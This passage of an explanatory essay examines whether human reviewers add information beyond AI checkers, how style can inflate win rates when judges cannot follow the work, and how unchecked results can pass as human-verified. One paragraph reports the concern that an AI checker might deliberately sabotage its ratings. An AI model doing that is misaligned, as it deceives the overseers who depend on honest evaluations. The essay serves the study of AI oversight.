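A person's overall catch rate doesn't show whether they add anything to an AI checker. Suppose the checker catches 40 of 50 flawed outputs and accepts the other 10 along with 900 sound ones, so 1.1% of what it accepts is flawed. Two people each catch 30 of the 50 flawed outputs and wrongly reject 10% of sound ones. If they reviewed what the AI accepted, the first would catch 6 of the 10 flawed outputs and lower the flawed share to 0.5%. The second would catch only 1 and leave the share at 1.1%. The second person adds no information about the outputs this AI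 accepts, despite catching 60% of the flawed outputs overall.

People may therefore remain useful as long as they make different mistakes from AI. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 5.1% for a person and an AI and 3.4% for two people. A human reviewer is thus more likely than a second AI to add a new criticism to an AI's review, although that criticism can be wrong.

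Another reason Jain and colleagues give for keeping people involved is that an AI checker might deliberately sabotage its ratings. But people can protect against that only if they can detect it. The researchers also expect reliable expert answers to test against to become harder to get. An organisation could then fail to notice when its human evaluators stop adding information.

### What failing judges do to a score

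When judges can follow only some of the work, a much better AI may get the same win rate as a merely polished one. If they can follow even less, the polished one can come out ahead. Suppose model A's work is better than the human expert's in 90% of pairs but reads no more smoothly. Model B's work is better in only half of the pairs, but it is so polished that judges who can't follow the content choose it 90% of the time. If judges can follow a share *u* of the pairs, and polish has nothing to do with quality, then

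$$\text{win rate} = u \times \text{share of better work} + (1-u) \times \text{share won on style}$$

| Pairs that judges can follow | Model A's win rate | Model B's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 82% | 58% |
| 40% | 66% | 74% |
| 0% | 50% | 90% |

Once judges can follow fewer than half of the pairs, the worse model scores higher. When they can follow none, the win rate measures only style, so a developer who trains for a higher win rate is training for style. As with GDPval, agreement among the judges wouldn't reveal the problem.

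Human judges who can't recognize a good answer can also score an AI too low. Manheim imagines a medical AI whose best treatments look wrong to every doctor. Doctors would rate it below an ordinary AI that prescribes what they expect, and a developer who trusted their ratings would release the ordinary one.

A score from human experts also carries an authority that an automatic score lacks. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) warns that when an AI hands its work to a person, an unchecked result can be mistaken for a human-verified one. It recommends treating human review like any other test by recording what reviewers looked at and how often they were right.
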